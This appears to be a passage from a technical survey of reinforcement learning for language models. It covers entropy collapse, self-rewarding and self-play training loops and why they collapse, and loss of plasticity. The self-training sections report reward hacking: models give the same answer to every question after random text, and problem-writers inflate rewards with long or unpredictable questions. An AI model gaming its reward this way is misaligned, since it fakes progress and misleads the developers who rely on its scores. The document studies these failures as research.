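Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same crossover in real models. They compared models with 7 to 32 billion weights before and after RLVR, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the originals did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights scored about nine points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

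They also followed one model with 7 billion weights through its training. The table gives its pass@1 and pass@256 on the problems it trained on and on similar new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only three on the new ones, and pass@256 on the new problems fell by more than four points. Most of the later improvement in pass@1 was therefore specific to problems the model had already trained on.

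On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, another original model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. This result could partly reflect luck, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found valid reasoning for five of six such problems from the original model and four of six from the trained one. The trained model also solved fewer problems in a programming sample, where guesses almost never pass the tests. It failed four problems that the original had solved and solved one that the original had not.

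Lower entropy explained only part of the loss. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until the two models' entropy matched, it still solved fewer problems than the original over many attempts. They conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but doesn't give it new ones. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model did raise pass@k at every k they tested. Those solutions come from outside the loop, so they can add methods the model would almost never have sampled.

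Other studies disagree about how general this is. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) also found that, given many attempts, trained models generally lost more solutions than they gained. The main reply is *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed however many attempts it had. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three trained models with between 7 and 9 billion weights also kept a clear lead over their originals, but the comparison stopped at 16 attempts, which may be too few for the originals to catch up.

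Jin and colleagues' results fall between these positions. With 64 attempts, GRPO raised the share of mathematics problems solved from 68% to between 71% and 74%, depending on the number of updates per batch. On programming and instruction-following tests, which the training hadn't covered, the share fell from 55% to about 53%. Whether training appears to widen or narrow a model's abilities therefore depends on the number of attempts, the kind of problem and the length of training.

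These tests also can't show that a solution has disappeared altogether. In the worked example, the trained model still solves problem B once in a thousand attempts on average, so it would have a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. Further training could make that solution common again if the model sampled it, but with eight answers per group, the model would sample it only about once in 125 visits to the problem.

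### Remedies and their effects

Several remedies act on the updates that lower entropy most. The simplest, Clip-Higher, raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. A helpful token with a probability of 1% can then rise to 1.28% instead of 1.2% before clipping stops the increase. Xu and colleagues found that the upper limit tended to block updates that would have raised entropy, while the lower limit tended to block updates that would have reduced it. Consistent with this, *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it.

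Cui and colleagues' two methods target the small fraction of tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov ignores the updates for some of these tokens, and KL-Cov penalises large changes to their probabilities. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running these methods with the verl training software, gives average scores on seven mathematics tests. A model with 7 billion weights scored 38.6 with GRPO, 38.8 with Clip-Higher, 40.4 with Clip-Cov and 40.6 with KL-Cov. A model with 32 billion weights scored 45.8, 47.2, 50.3 and 52.2 respectively. When entropy had levelled off under GRPO, it was still more than ten times higher under KL-Cov.

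An older remedy, the entropy bonus, adds a constant multiple of the entropy to the reward. It works well in games and robotics, but *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports weak or no gains for language models. Very few of the immense number of possible texts are correct, so a bonus for variety can mostly encourage new mistakes. Jin and colleagues used an adaptive version, which applies the bonus only when entropy drops below a target. They also devised a method that gives successful answers less weight in the update when entropy is too low.

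Their experiments compared all these methods on the same model. In the table, "single attempt" is the average score on five mathematics tests, and the last column covers the programming and instruction-following tests.

| Method | Policy entropy | Maths, single attempt | Maths, pass@64 | Other tasks, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not given | 20.4 | 68.4 | 55.3 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.02 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 52.5 |
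| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.12 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 53.2 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.54 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 49.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 51.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 51.6 |
| Adaptive bonus | 0.31 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 51.1 |
| Less weight on successes | 0.19 | 45.7 | 73.2 | 50.0 |

Entropy varied about thirtyfold between the trained models, but their single-attempt scores stayed within about two points of each other. The single-attempt gains that Cui and colleagues measured didn't recur here. All the remedies raised pass@64 in mathematics compared with GRPO at four updates per batch, but updating once per batch did about as well as most of them. No method restored the original model's pass@64 on other tasks. Small differences may be noise, since two of the mathematics tests have only 30 problems each and solving one more problem on either raises the average by 0.7 points.

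Attempts to keep entropy up can also fail in other ways. Verma tried several remedies on the search agent. A weak entropy bonus didn't stop the collapse, and a strong one made the output incoherent. Clip-Higher only delayed the fall. When Verma added Clip-Cov to it, entropy settled at about 0.73 and then declined slowly to 0.64. Accuracy on two sets of questions still rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points between steps 500 and 750, while entropy was declining. These are single runs on one task, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of which method works best.

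Yu and colleagues had a much worse result with Clip-Cov. One of their models fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on a mathematics test within 400 steps. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and it almost stopped giving final answers in the required form. Nearly every answer then failed, so the rewards differed too little for the model to recover. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes a less extreme form of this problem, in which Clip-Higher prevents entropy from collapsing but performance still stalls later. When entropy is too high, random variation obscures the signal from the rewards.

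### Why raw entropy is a poor target

Policy entropy counts every kind of uncertainty, including uncertainty between different mistakes. Yu and colleagues separate the parts with an exact formula. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability p, the entropy of its whole answers is

H = h(p) + p × H(correct answers) + (1 − p) × H(wrong answers),

where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be right.

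Suppose a model has two equally common correct methods and ten equally common kinds of mistake, and training raises its success rate from 20% to 90%. Entropy falls from 2.48 to 1.18, and the effective number of kinds of answer falls from about 12 to just over 3. The model still uses both correct methods equally often and has only become less likely to make mistakes, so an entropy bonus would work against an improvement.

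In all 12 trained models that Yu and colleagues examined, token entropy was higher in failed answers than in successful answers to the same problems, although in two models the difference could have been due to chance. Fewer failures would therefore lower average entropy even if the correct answers stayed as varied as before. One training method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but the models trained with it still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in a standard mathematics test.

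The team therefore measured the effective number of distinct solution methods among correct answers with valid reasoning. A language model judged the reasoning, and people checked how the answers were grouped into solution methods. Across six training methods, models with 3 and 7 billion weights kept between 84% and 99.9% of their original effective number. GRPO kept 94% in the smaller model and 90% in the larger. The number fell in every case, but by much less than the collapse in token entropy suggests. Models that kept more solution methods tended to have a higher pass@64, though this comparison included only five or six training methods at each size, with one run of each.

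Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, built this distinction into the reward. Their method, VEPO, adds a bonus based on

−Σ r(y) p(y) ln p(y),

where r(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Only correct answers count, and among these the less probable ones get a stronger push. In a model with 7 billion weights, the average score over six mathematics tests was 58.9% with GRPO, 59.2% with an ordinary entropy bonus and 61.1% with VEPO. With 32 attempts per problem, the three methods solved 77.2%, 76.9% and 78.5%.

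Samples with more correct answers could contain more methods for that reason alone, so Fu and colleagues also compared samples of exactly eight correct answers to each of 441 problems. GRPO's samples contained an average of 2.31 distinct methods and VEPO's contained 2.68, with effective numbers of 1.97 and 2.24. This is good evidence that the bonus preserves useful variety better than GRPO, but without the same count for the original model, it isn't clear whether VEPO added methods or only lost fewer. The bonus may also favour longer answers, because they usually have a lower total probability.

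### Searching with altered copies of a model

Evolution strategies keep the verifier but change how the model explores. They make copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, score each copy's answers, and move the original weights towards the changes that scored best. The copies can differ in which problems they solve. If one copy solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10%, and each tries once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 91%. If a single model that solves the problem 50% of the time tries twice, the chance is 75%.

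Ba and colleagues prove that this advantage survives only under certain conditions when the changes are merged back into one model. They also compared evolution strategies with GRPO on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, using the same amount of computation. GRPO raised average pass@1 more than evolution strategies did, but evolution strategies also raised average pass@16 and pass@32, and ended above GRPO on both. After training on school mathematics problems, the GRPO models scored below the original models at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. In one model tracked during training, entropy fell substantially under GRPO but changed little under evolution strategies.

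### Small experiments and frontier models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion weights, many of them Qwen models, trained fairly briefly and mostly on mathematics. Yue and colleagues point out that their models could not revise their answers after feedback. A system that can run experiments, use a proof checker and build on earlier attempts may reach solutions that it would almost never produce in a single answer.

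By late 2026, models whose training included reinforcement learning had settled long-open mathematical questions. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems, with a proof that originally came from an internal Anthropic model. The most advanced models have kept progressing despite the narrowing seen in small experiments. But such a proof doesn't show whether reinforcement learning gave the model a new ability or made it easier to use what it had already learned from its other training.

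## Models that set their own problems or grade their own answers

Training with a verifier still depends on people to write the problems and supply the answers or tests. In several newer designs, the model writes its own problems, grades its own answers, or does both. Scores usually rise at first, sometimes as fast as they would with answers supplied by people. Later they tend to level off or fall, and in the worst cases the model gives the same answer to every question.

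### What each design takes from outside

In the simplest design, people supply the problems but not the answers. The model answers each problem many times, and training rewards the most common answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues call this Self-Rewarded Training in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). A model's most common answer to a mathematics problem is right more often than a single answer, and the method relies on this.

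Voting doesn't work for stories or essays, because no two answers match. The model can instead judge its own answers, with people supplying only the tasks and scoring instructions. But superficial features can easily mislead a model judge. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 150 examples designed around misleading length, formatting or tone. GPT-5.1 preferred the better answer 54% of the time, or 75% with a written rubric. A model trained on such judgements could learn to write longer or more confident answers instead of better ones.

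Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without human problems as well. R-Zero uses two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers them. Each round has four steps:

1. The Challenger writes a batch of problems, and the Solver answers each one several times.
2. GRPO updates the Challenger, giving the highest rewards to problems on which about half the Solver's answers agree.
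3. The updated Challenger writes more problems, and a filter drops those with very high or very low agreement.
4. GRPO updates the Solver on the remaining problems, rewarding answers that match the majority.

If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2|p − ½| − repetition penalty.

The penalty grows with the number of similarly worded problems in the batch. Apart from the original model, only the prompt, a format check and the wording comparison come from outside.

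*Absolute Zero* (2025) also has a model write its own problems, but these are programming tasks, and running the code gives the right answers. The design therefore uses an outside verifier, although it takes no problems from outside. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* that the proposer, which writes the problems, receives a reward of 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always fails. For example, a problem solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875.

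### How a vote can reinforce a wrong answer

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer A to a problem 40% of the time, the right answer B 35% of the time and another wrong answer C 25% of the time. A typical group of 20 answers contains eight As, seven Bs and five Cs. A wins the vote, so each A gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0. With a mean reward of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.49, GRPO gives each A an advantage of +1.22 and each B or C an advantage of −0.82, so training discourages each B, the right answer, as strongly as each C.

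If each update doubles A's odds against the other two answers, their shares change as follows:

| Updates | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | 7% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% | 2% |

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model's most likely answer drives that answer's probability towards 1, whether or not it is correct, though real updates are less regular than the proof assumes. Once all the answers in a group sampled for a problem agree, the model learns nothing more from that problem.

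The same rule helps when the most common answer is right. If A were right, the same five updates would have raised accuracy from 40% to 96%. Suppose that in a set of 100 problems, the right answer is the most common on 60, at 40% of attempts, and the second most common on the other 40, at 35%, as in the example. A single attempt is then right 38% of the time on average, and the most common answer is right on 60% of the problems. Training on the vote can therefore raise single-attempt accuracy to nearly 60%, but the model would then almost never solve the other 40 problems.

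Researchers call a difference like the one between 38% and 60% a generation–verification gap, or solver–verifier gap, because the model is better at picking out a correct answer than at producing one. Training closes the gap, because once all the answers agree, a vote is no better than a single attempt. The 60% limit is only approximate for a real model, since practice on one problem also changes the model's answers to other problems.

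Chance also affects which answer wins, especially when the model gives few answers. If it gives three and breaks ties at random, A wins the vote 42% of the time, B 35% and C 23%, almost the same as their original shares. With 32 answers, A wins about 59% of the time. B could get ahead through a few lucky votes, and later votes would reinforce its lead.

R-Zero's Challenger would receive a reward of 0.8 for writing this problem, before any repetition penalty. The reward favours problems on which the Solver's answers are split. These problems leave the most room for learning, but the majority answer is also more likely to be wrong than on problems where nearly all the answers agree.

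### Early gains and a sudden collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics problems, sampling 32 answers to each problem, and tested it on three other sets of competition problems. With each collection, training by voting roughly doubled the original model's accuracy at its peak. With two of them, the peak matched the best result of training with the true answers.

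The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 mostly competition-level problems. Accuracy on it at first rose as fast as it did in training on true answers, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then fell steeply. When accuracy fell, the reward rose suddenly and the model's output probabilities moved sharply away from their starting values. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. Training on true answers continued to produce gradual gains. The voting method also collapsed on one of the easier collections after more than two passes through the data.

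This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended task. When a vote sets the reward, a model that always answers 0 gets full marks on every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B, which was trained on science questions with the same kind of reward. By step 846, the model was giving 0 as its final answer even after correctly working out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula.

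The reasoning in these examples remained intact, unlike in the DAPO run. *Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise found that scores on programming and general-knowledge tests were similar before and after a collapse caused by voting. Rewarding the model's own confidence did different damage by concentrating its probability on very few tokens.

Collapse didn't occur when Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model settled on one answer to each problem and then stopped improving. They suggest that on a small set the model's answers soon agree, leaving it nothing more to learn from, while a large set keeps supplying new problems until giving them all the same answer becomes the easiest way to agree. Even on a small set, agreement can be misleading. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on AIME 2024, agreement rose much faster with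 voting than with true answers, without a matching rise in accuracy.

### R-Zero over 15 rounds

R-Zero's published gains come from short runs. Huang and colleagues report that three iterations raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on general reasoning tests by 3.81 points and the smaller OctoThinker-3B's by 3.65. When Yu, Liang and colleagues repeated the method, the average score over nine mathematics and general tests rose from 41.9 to 48.2 for a model with 4 billion weights and from 49.9 to 53.7 for one with 8 billion.

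In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on the smaller model for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked at round 4, levelled off, and began to decline at round 9. The table shows results from eight attempts at each of 500 held-out problems. Path entropy measures how varied the solution methods are, and the last column gives the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem.

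| Round | pass@1 | pass@8 | Path entropy | Distinct correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 1.89 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 1.91 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 1.85 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 1.54 | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.17 | 1.41 |

Pass@k and single-attempt accuracy both fell in this loop, unlike in the reinforcement learning runs where pass@k fell but single-attempt accuracy improved. The number of distinct correct solutions fell by 47% from round 4. Part of that drop reflects fewer correct answers, since eight attempts produced about 3.4 of them at round 4 and 2.3 at round 15, a fall of 33%.

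To predict the decline, Wang and colleagues devised a measure called learnable information gain. They train a small language model on the problems and solutions from round t − 1, then measure how badly it predicts the text of each round. If L is the average negative log-probability per token, the gain at round t is

C = L(round t) − L(round t − 1).

With a perfect fit, C equals the divergence between the two rounds' text (a measure of how much their probabilities differ) plus the change in entropy. A value near zero can therefore mean that the new text is the same as the old, or that it changed but became less varied, so that the two terms cancelled out. C also does not distinguish new ideas from new mistakes.

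C still worked well as a warning. It reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked and six rounds before the decline began. Reward variance, policy entropy and two measures of variety in wording fluctuated without revealing the problem. Wang and colleagues also monitored six self-training methods, and the warning came one to four rounds before peak accuracy in each.

### Checking the problems and checking the answers

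The decline could come from bad problems, bad grading or both. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote short Python programs as the proposer, then predicted what they would print as the solver. A filter, when switched on, admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. The solver's reward depended either on Python's output or on agreement among 16 answers. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, as judged either by Python's output or by the output the proposer had predicted.

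They repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial programming language whose programs always produce a single whole number. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the artificial language. The table gives its accuracy after training.

| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
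| On | Agreement | True output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Own prediction | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | True output | Own prediction | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Own prediction | 0.7% | 18% |

Rewarding agreement worked nearly as well as rewarding true answers when the filter was on, but every Python run collapsed without it. The proposer had started to write programs whose output depended on random settings or on how Python displayed numbers, and even a solver rewarded for true answers could not learn to predict that output. The artificial language made such programs impossible. Solvers trained on it without the filter stayed near their starting accuracy when rewarded for true answers, but still declined when rewarded for agreement.

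Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the data matters more than calibrating the reward. That fairly summarizes the Python results, but the filter is an outside check, since it runs every program. The results from the artificial language also show that a truthful reward can prevent collapse when the problems are unambiguous, even if it doesn't produce much learning.

They also report that without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when the proposer had access to Python's output. They think the proposer's cleaner problems made agreement easier for the solver to reach. In the artificial language, however, the solver with the better-informed proposer ended at 38%, above the 18% reached with the other.

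When the filter admitted 5% of the programs that should have failed, test accuracy barely changed, but the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 65% when the filter admitted 20% of these programs, but only 0.4% when it admitted 40%. A developer who watched only test scores might therefore miss how far the reward had already diverged from true accuracy.

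Progress stopped even with the strict filter. In the run with truthful rewards for both roles, accuracy rose quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly until about step 440 as the solver reused old problems, and then stagnated. In a strictly filtered run with agreement rewards, eventually fewer than 1% of new proposals were suitable for training. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the proposer's limited ability to write new problems of the right difficulty for the solver.

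### Collapse with an outside grader

A model can also collapse when both the problems and the grading come from outside. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models on programming problems with an automatic grader. In a single long run, the score of a model with 7 billion weights rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Lin used REINFORCE, a simpler training method than GRPO, and didn't compare each answer with the rest of its group.

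Some of this movement may have been noise. In a series of 50-step runs, each continuing from the previous run's saved model, the first run ended at 6% and the next began at 63%. The model presumably hadn't changed in between, so these scores must depend heavily on which problems are in a batch. Lin also restarted training from step 150 of the long run, after the apparent collapse. That 20-step run began at 41% but ended at zero, whereas a run restarted from step 50 ended at 81%.

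After ten consecutive 20-step runs, the larger model's score, averaged over several series, was 11.8% with REINFORCE and 20.7% with GRPO. GRPO preserved more of the gains from one run to the next, but within each run the score still fell by about 17 points from its peak. A penalty for moving away from a reference model didn't prevent collapse.

### What the experiments rule out

A closing gap between solving and checking can explain why scores level off, but not why they fall. In the example with 100 problems, accuracy should rise to 60% and stay there. Shafayat and colleagues tested this by using the original model's majority answers as fixed labels throughout training. Many of these labels must have been wrong, yet accuracy rose about as far as with continually updated votes, and training was much more stable. Wrong labels alone therefore didn't cause the collapse. It also required the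 votes to change with the model, which let the model increase its reward by agreeing with itself.

R-Zero's Challenger seems to have hacked its reward in a different way. Yu, Liang and colleagues found that a measure of the variety of word pairs in its questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. The measure then recovered, but only because the questions had become extremely long and so contained more distinct word pairs. The questions also became harder, mainly because they were longer. The unfiltered Python experiment shows a similar failure, because the proposer earns a high reward for a program with unpredictable output.

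A shortage of suitable problems best explains the stagnation under Pu and colleagues' strict filter, where neither agreement nor ambiguous programs had destroyed the reward. But it can't fully explain Lin's results, because that model didn't write its own problems. Unstable updates from small batches are a plausible cause there, and changing only the batch size would test this directly. The improvement with GRPO also suggests that the update rule matters.

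The experiments also differ in whether variety fell before performance did. In Wang and colleagues' R-Zero run, the variety of solutions peaked one round before accuracy and both then fell together, but the early changes were too small to show that one caused the other. In the DAPO run, final answers lost their variety as accuracy collapsed. The text before those answers had become almost random, so a measure of token entropy could have wrongly suggested that variety was increasing. The strictly filtered Python loop stagnated without a measured fall in variety, though it had nearly run out of usable new problems. Lin suspects that solutions became less varied, but tracked only pass@1 during training.

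### Remedies and how long they worked

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks ways of checking a model's work from strongest (formal verifiers) to weakest (the model's own assessment). It finds that demonstrated gains tended to follow this order. An outside check does not always work, as Lin's experiments show, but in Pu and colleagues' experiment it allowed a loop that would otherwise have collapsed to keep improving for about 440 steps.

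Keeping some human examples can help maintain the supply of problems. Yu, Liang and colleagues tested this with R-Few, a version of R-Zero that shows the Challenger up to five human examples at a time. The Solver trains on a mixture of human and synthetic problems of medium difficulty. In SPICE, another self-training method, the Challenger draws both questions and answers from a collection of documents. The table gives average scores on the nine tests mentioned earlier.

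| Method | Outside material | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | none | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero | code execution | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| SPICE | documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | about 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

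R-Few reached a plateau later than R-Zero, and its questions stayed varied and about the same length. Choosing medium-difficulty problems also contributed to the gain, so the human examples don't account for all of it. The Solver trained for only 100 steps, so it is unclear whether the benefit would last through a much longer run.

Human examples may help because models left to themselves choose a narrow range of problems. Yu, Mou and colleagues asked several models to write 1,000 requests each. The effective number of distinct meanings in GPT-5.5's requests was only 11. The best prompting method reached 29 when it started from a whole dataset of human instructions. *Dr. Zero* (2026) instead gives its proposer and solver access to a search engine, so new facts can enter without human-written problems.

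Another approach, used in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), has several variants of the Solver answer each problem and rewards the Challenger when their majority answers differ. This can reveal mistakes that a single model makes consistently, but only if the variants make different mistakes. If they all favoured A in the earlier example, their agreement would be as misleading as one model's. Methods that refine the vote itself have the same limit. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), they reduce the reinforcement of wrong answers but still depend on what the model already tends to say.

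Choosing easier problems lets voting work for longer. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only a third of DAPO's problems, either those on which the original model's answers agreed most or those it solved most often. With either selection, they saw no reward hacking over three passes through the data, and the model became about as accurate as one trained on all of DAPO with true answers. This fits the worked example, since the majority is more likely to be right on easy problems. Selecting by agreement also requires no true answers.

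Early stopping preserves the best result but does not extend the gains. For the DAPO run, a labelled sample of 1% of the problems was enough to find a stopping point close to the peak on every test set. In Lin's ten-run series, stopping each run near its expected peak raised the larger model's final score with REINFORCE from 11.8% to 22.2%. That model had scored 25% at the start of the long run, so early stopping may have prevented damage more than it improved the model. Combining early stopping with GRPO gave a lower score, 17.0%, because one of the three series collapsed in its last run.

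Wang and colleagues' stopping rule, which needs no labelled problems, ends training when learnable information gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two consecutive rounds. Across the six methods they monitored, stopping by this rule gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% at the end of full training, and came within a point of the best available checkpoint. In their own version of the loop, which also gives more weight to unfamiliar text, the average mathematics score was 53.6 when training stopped. Adding outside problems that resembled the model's failures then raised it to 55.7.

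## Neural networks that lose the ability to learn

If a neural network trains on one new task after another for long enough, it learns each new task less well. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Self-training can stall because the model's own problems or grades mislead it, but loss of plasticity can occur even when people supply every example and every label is correct.

Loss of plasticity reduces a network's ability to learn new things, whereas in catastrophic forgetting, new training destroys what the network learned earlier. A network trained on French and then Spanish may forget its French but learn Spanish as easily as ever. If it had lost plasticity, it would have trouble learning Spanish, whether or not it retained its French.

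### Cats, houses and a walking robot

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes the reference experiment, which turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. In each task, the network went through 1,200 small training images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a lasting fall in accuracy would mean that the network was losing its ability to learn.

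Accuracy on the early tasks reached 88%. By the 2,000th task it had fallen to about the level of a linear network, which only adds up weighted pixel values. An earlier version of the paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports 89% for an early task and 77% for the 2,000th, so the error rate roughly doubled. The researchers reset the output layer before each task. This is a linear network's only layer, so it started afresh every time and its accuracy couldn't decline. By the end, the deep network's five additional layers gave it almost no advantage.

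In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise 100 classes of photographs, with five classes added at a time. More classes make the task harder, so Dohare and colleagues compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The earlier training helped at first but hurt accuracy after 40 classes. With all 100 classes, the network's accuracy was 5% lower than that of the one trained from scratch. Forgetting doesn't explain the gap, because the network kept training on the old classes too.

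The third experiment used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated ant-like robot to walk. When the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps, the robot did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. With constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every episode. Researchers typically stop such experiments at 3 million steps, so they would miss the collapse.

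The robot learned from its own movements, so its data changed as its behaviour did, even on the same floor. When it collapsed, it first forgot a good way of walking and then failed to relearn one. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar loss of the ability to learn in agents that cycled through a series of Atari games.

### What changes inside the network

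A network starts its first task with small random weights, but it starts each later task with the weights it had at the end of the previous one. In a test that needed less computation, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits in 800 tasks, rearranging the pixels in a new way for each task, and found three harmful changes in its weights.

Some of the network's units died, meaning that they output zero for every example. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If training makes the sum negative for every example, small changes to the unit's incoming weights no longer affect the error, so training stops adjusting them. At one setting, up to 25% of units had died after 800 tasks. The broader term "dormant" also covers units with very little activity, for instance less than 1% of their layer's average.

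The weights also grew. Large weights can make the error surface, which training descends step by step, curve much more sharply in some directions than in others. Suppose the surface is a bowl that curves 100 times as sharply in one direction as in another. A step size that reaches the bottom in the first direction covers only 1% of the distance in the second, and a larger step would overshoot in the first.

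Finally, the units' responses became more alike, which lowered the effective rank of the network's internal features. To calculate it, record the response of every unit in a layer to every example in a matrix. The matrix has singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which give the strengths of the independent patterns in the responses. Divide each by their sum to get its share p, and then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p ln p).

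This is the formula for the effective number of kinds, applied to patterns of response instead of outputs. In the table, two units respond to two images:

| Responses to image 1 | Responses to image 2 | Singular values | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2.0 |
| 1 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 1 | 1.8 and 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 | 1.0 |

In the second row, the ordinary rank is still 2 because the units differ slightly, but one pattern accounts for 90% of the total strength. In the third row, the second unit adds nothing.

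A network can do well on a single task with a low effective rank, since telling cats from houses, for example, may take only a few features. But the network starts the next task with those features, and that task may need different ones. If each task reduces the rank a little further, the network starts each new task with fewer features.

### Causes or symptoms?

All three changes accompany the loss of plasticity, but they may not cause it. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested possible causes using 128 agents trained by reinforcement learning on simple image tasks. At regular intervals, they trained a copy of each network on random new targets to see how well it could still learn. Weight size, the rank of the weights, the rank of the features and the number of inactive units were each associated with better learning in some tasks and worse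 in others. Lyle and colleagues concluded that none of the four was a robust cause.

That result rules out a single universal cause, but any of the four could still harm some networks. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that plasticity loss has several independent mechanisms, which can mask each other. For example, training stops adjusting the weights of dead units, so those weights stop growing. A network could therefore have small weights because many of its units had died.

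Dohare and colleagues' results also suggest that effective rank does not fully explain the loss of plasticity. On the rearranged digits, two methods that kept weights small produced a lower effective rank than ordinary training, yet the network lost less plasticity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, left all three measures about the same but made the loss of plasticity worse. Effective rank may still be a useful indicator in some settings. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) reports that effective rank correctly ranked the methods tested on the ImageNet pairs, though this result covers only one series of tasks.

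The shape of the error surface may be a more direct explanation. Lyle and colleagues found that networks from later in training made slower progress on new targets instead of getting stuck early. In a separate test, ordinary training sharpened the surface more than random changes of the same size did. Prakash, He and colleagues report in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that most of the useful directions of curvature vanish before a network fails on a new task. This would explain why learning is slow, but not why training damages the surface.

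### Restarting little-used units

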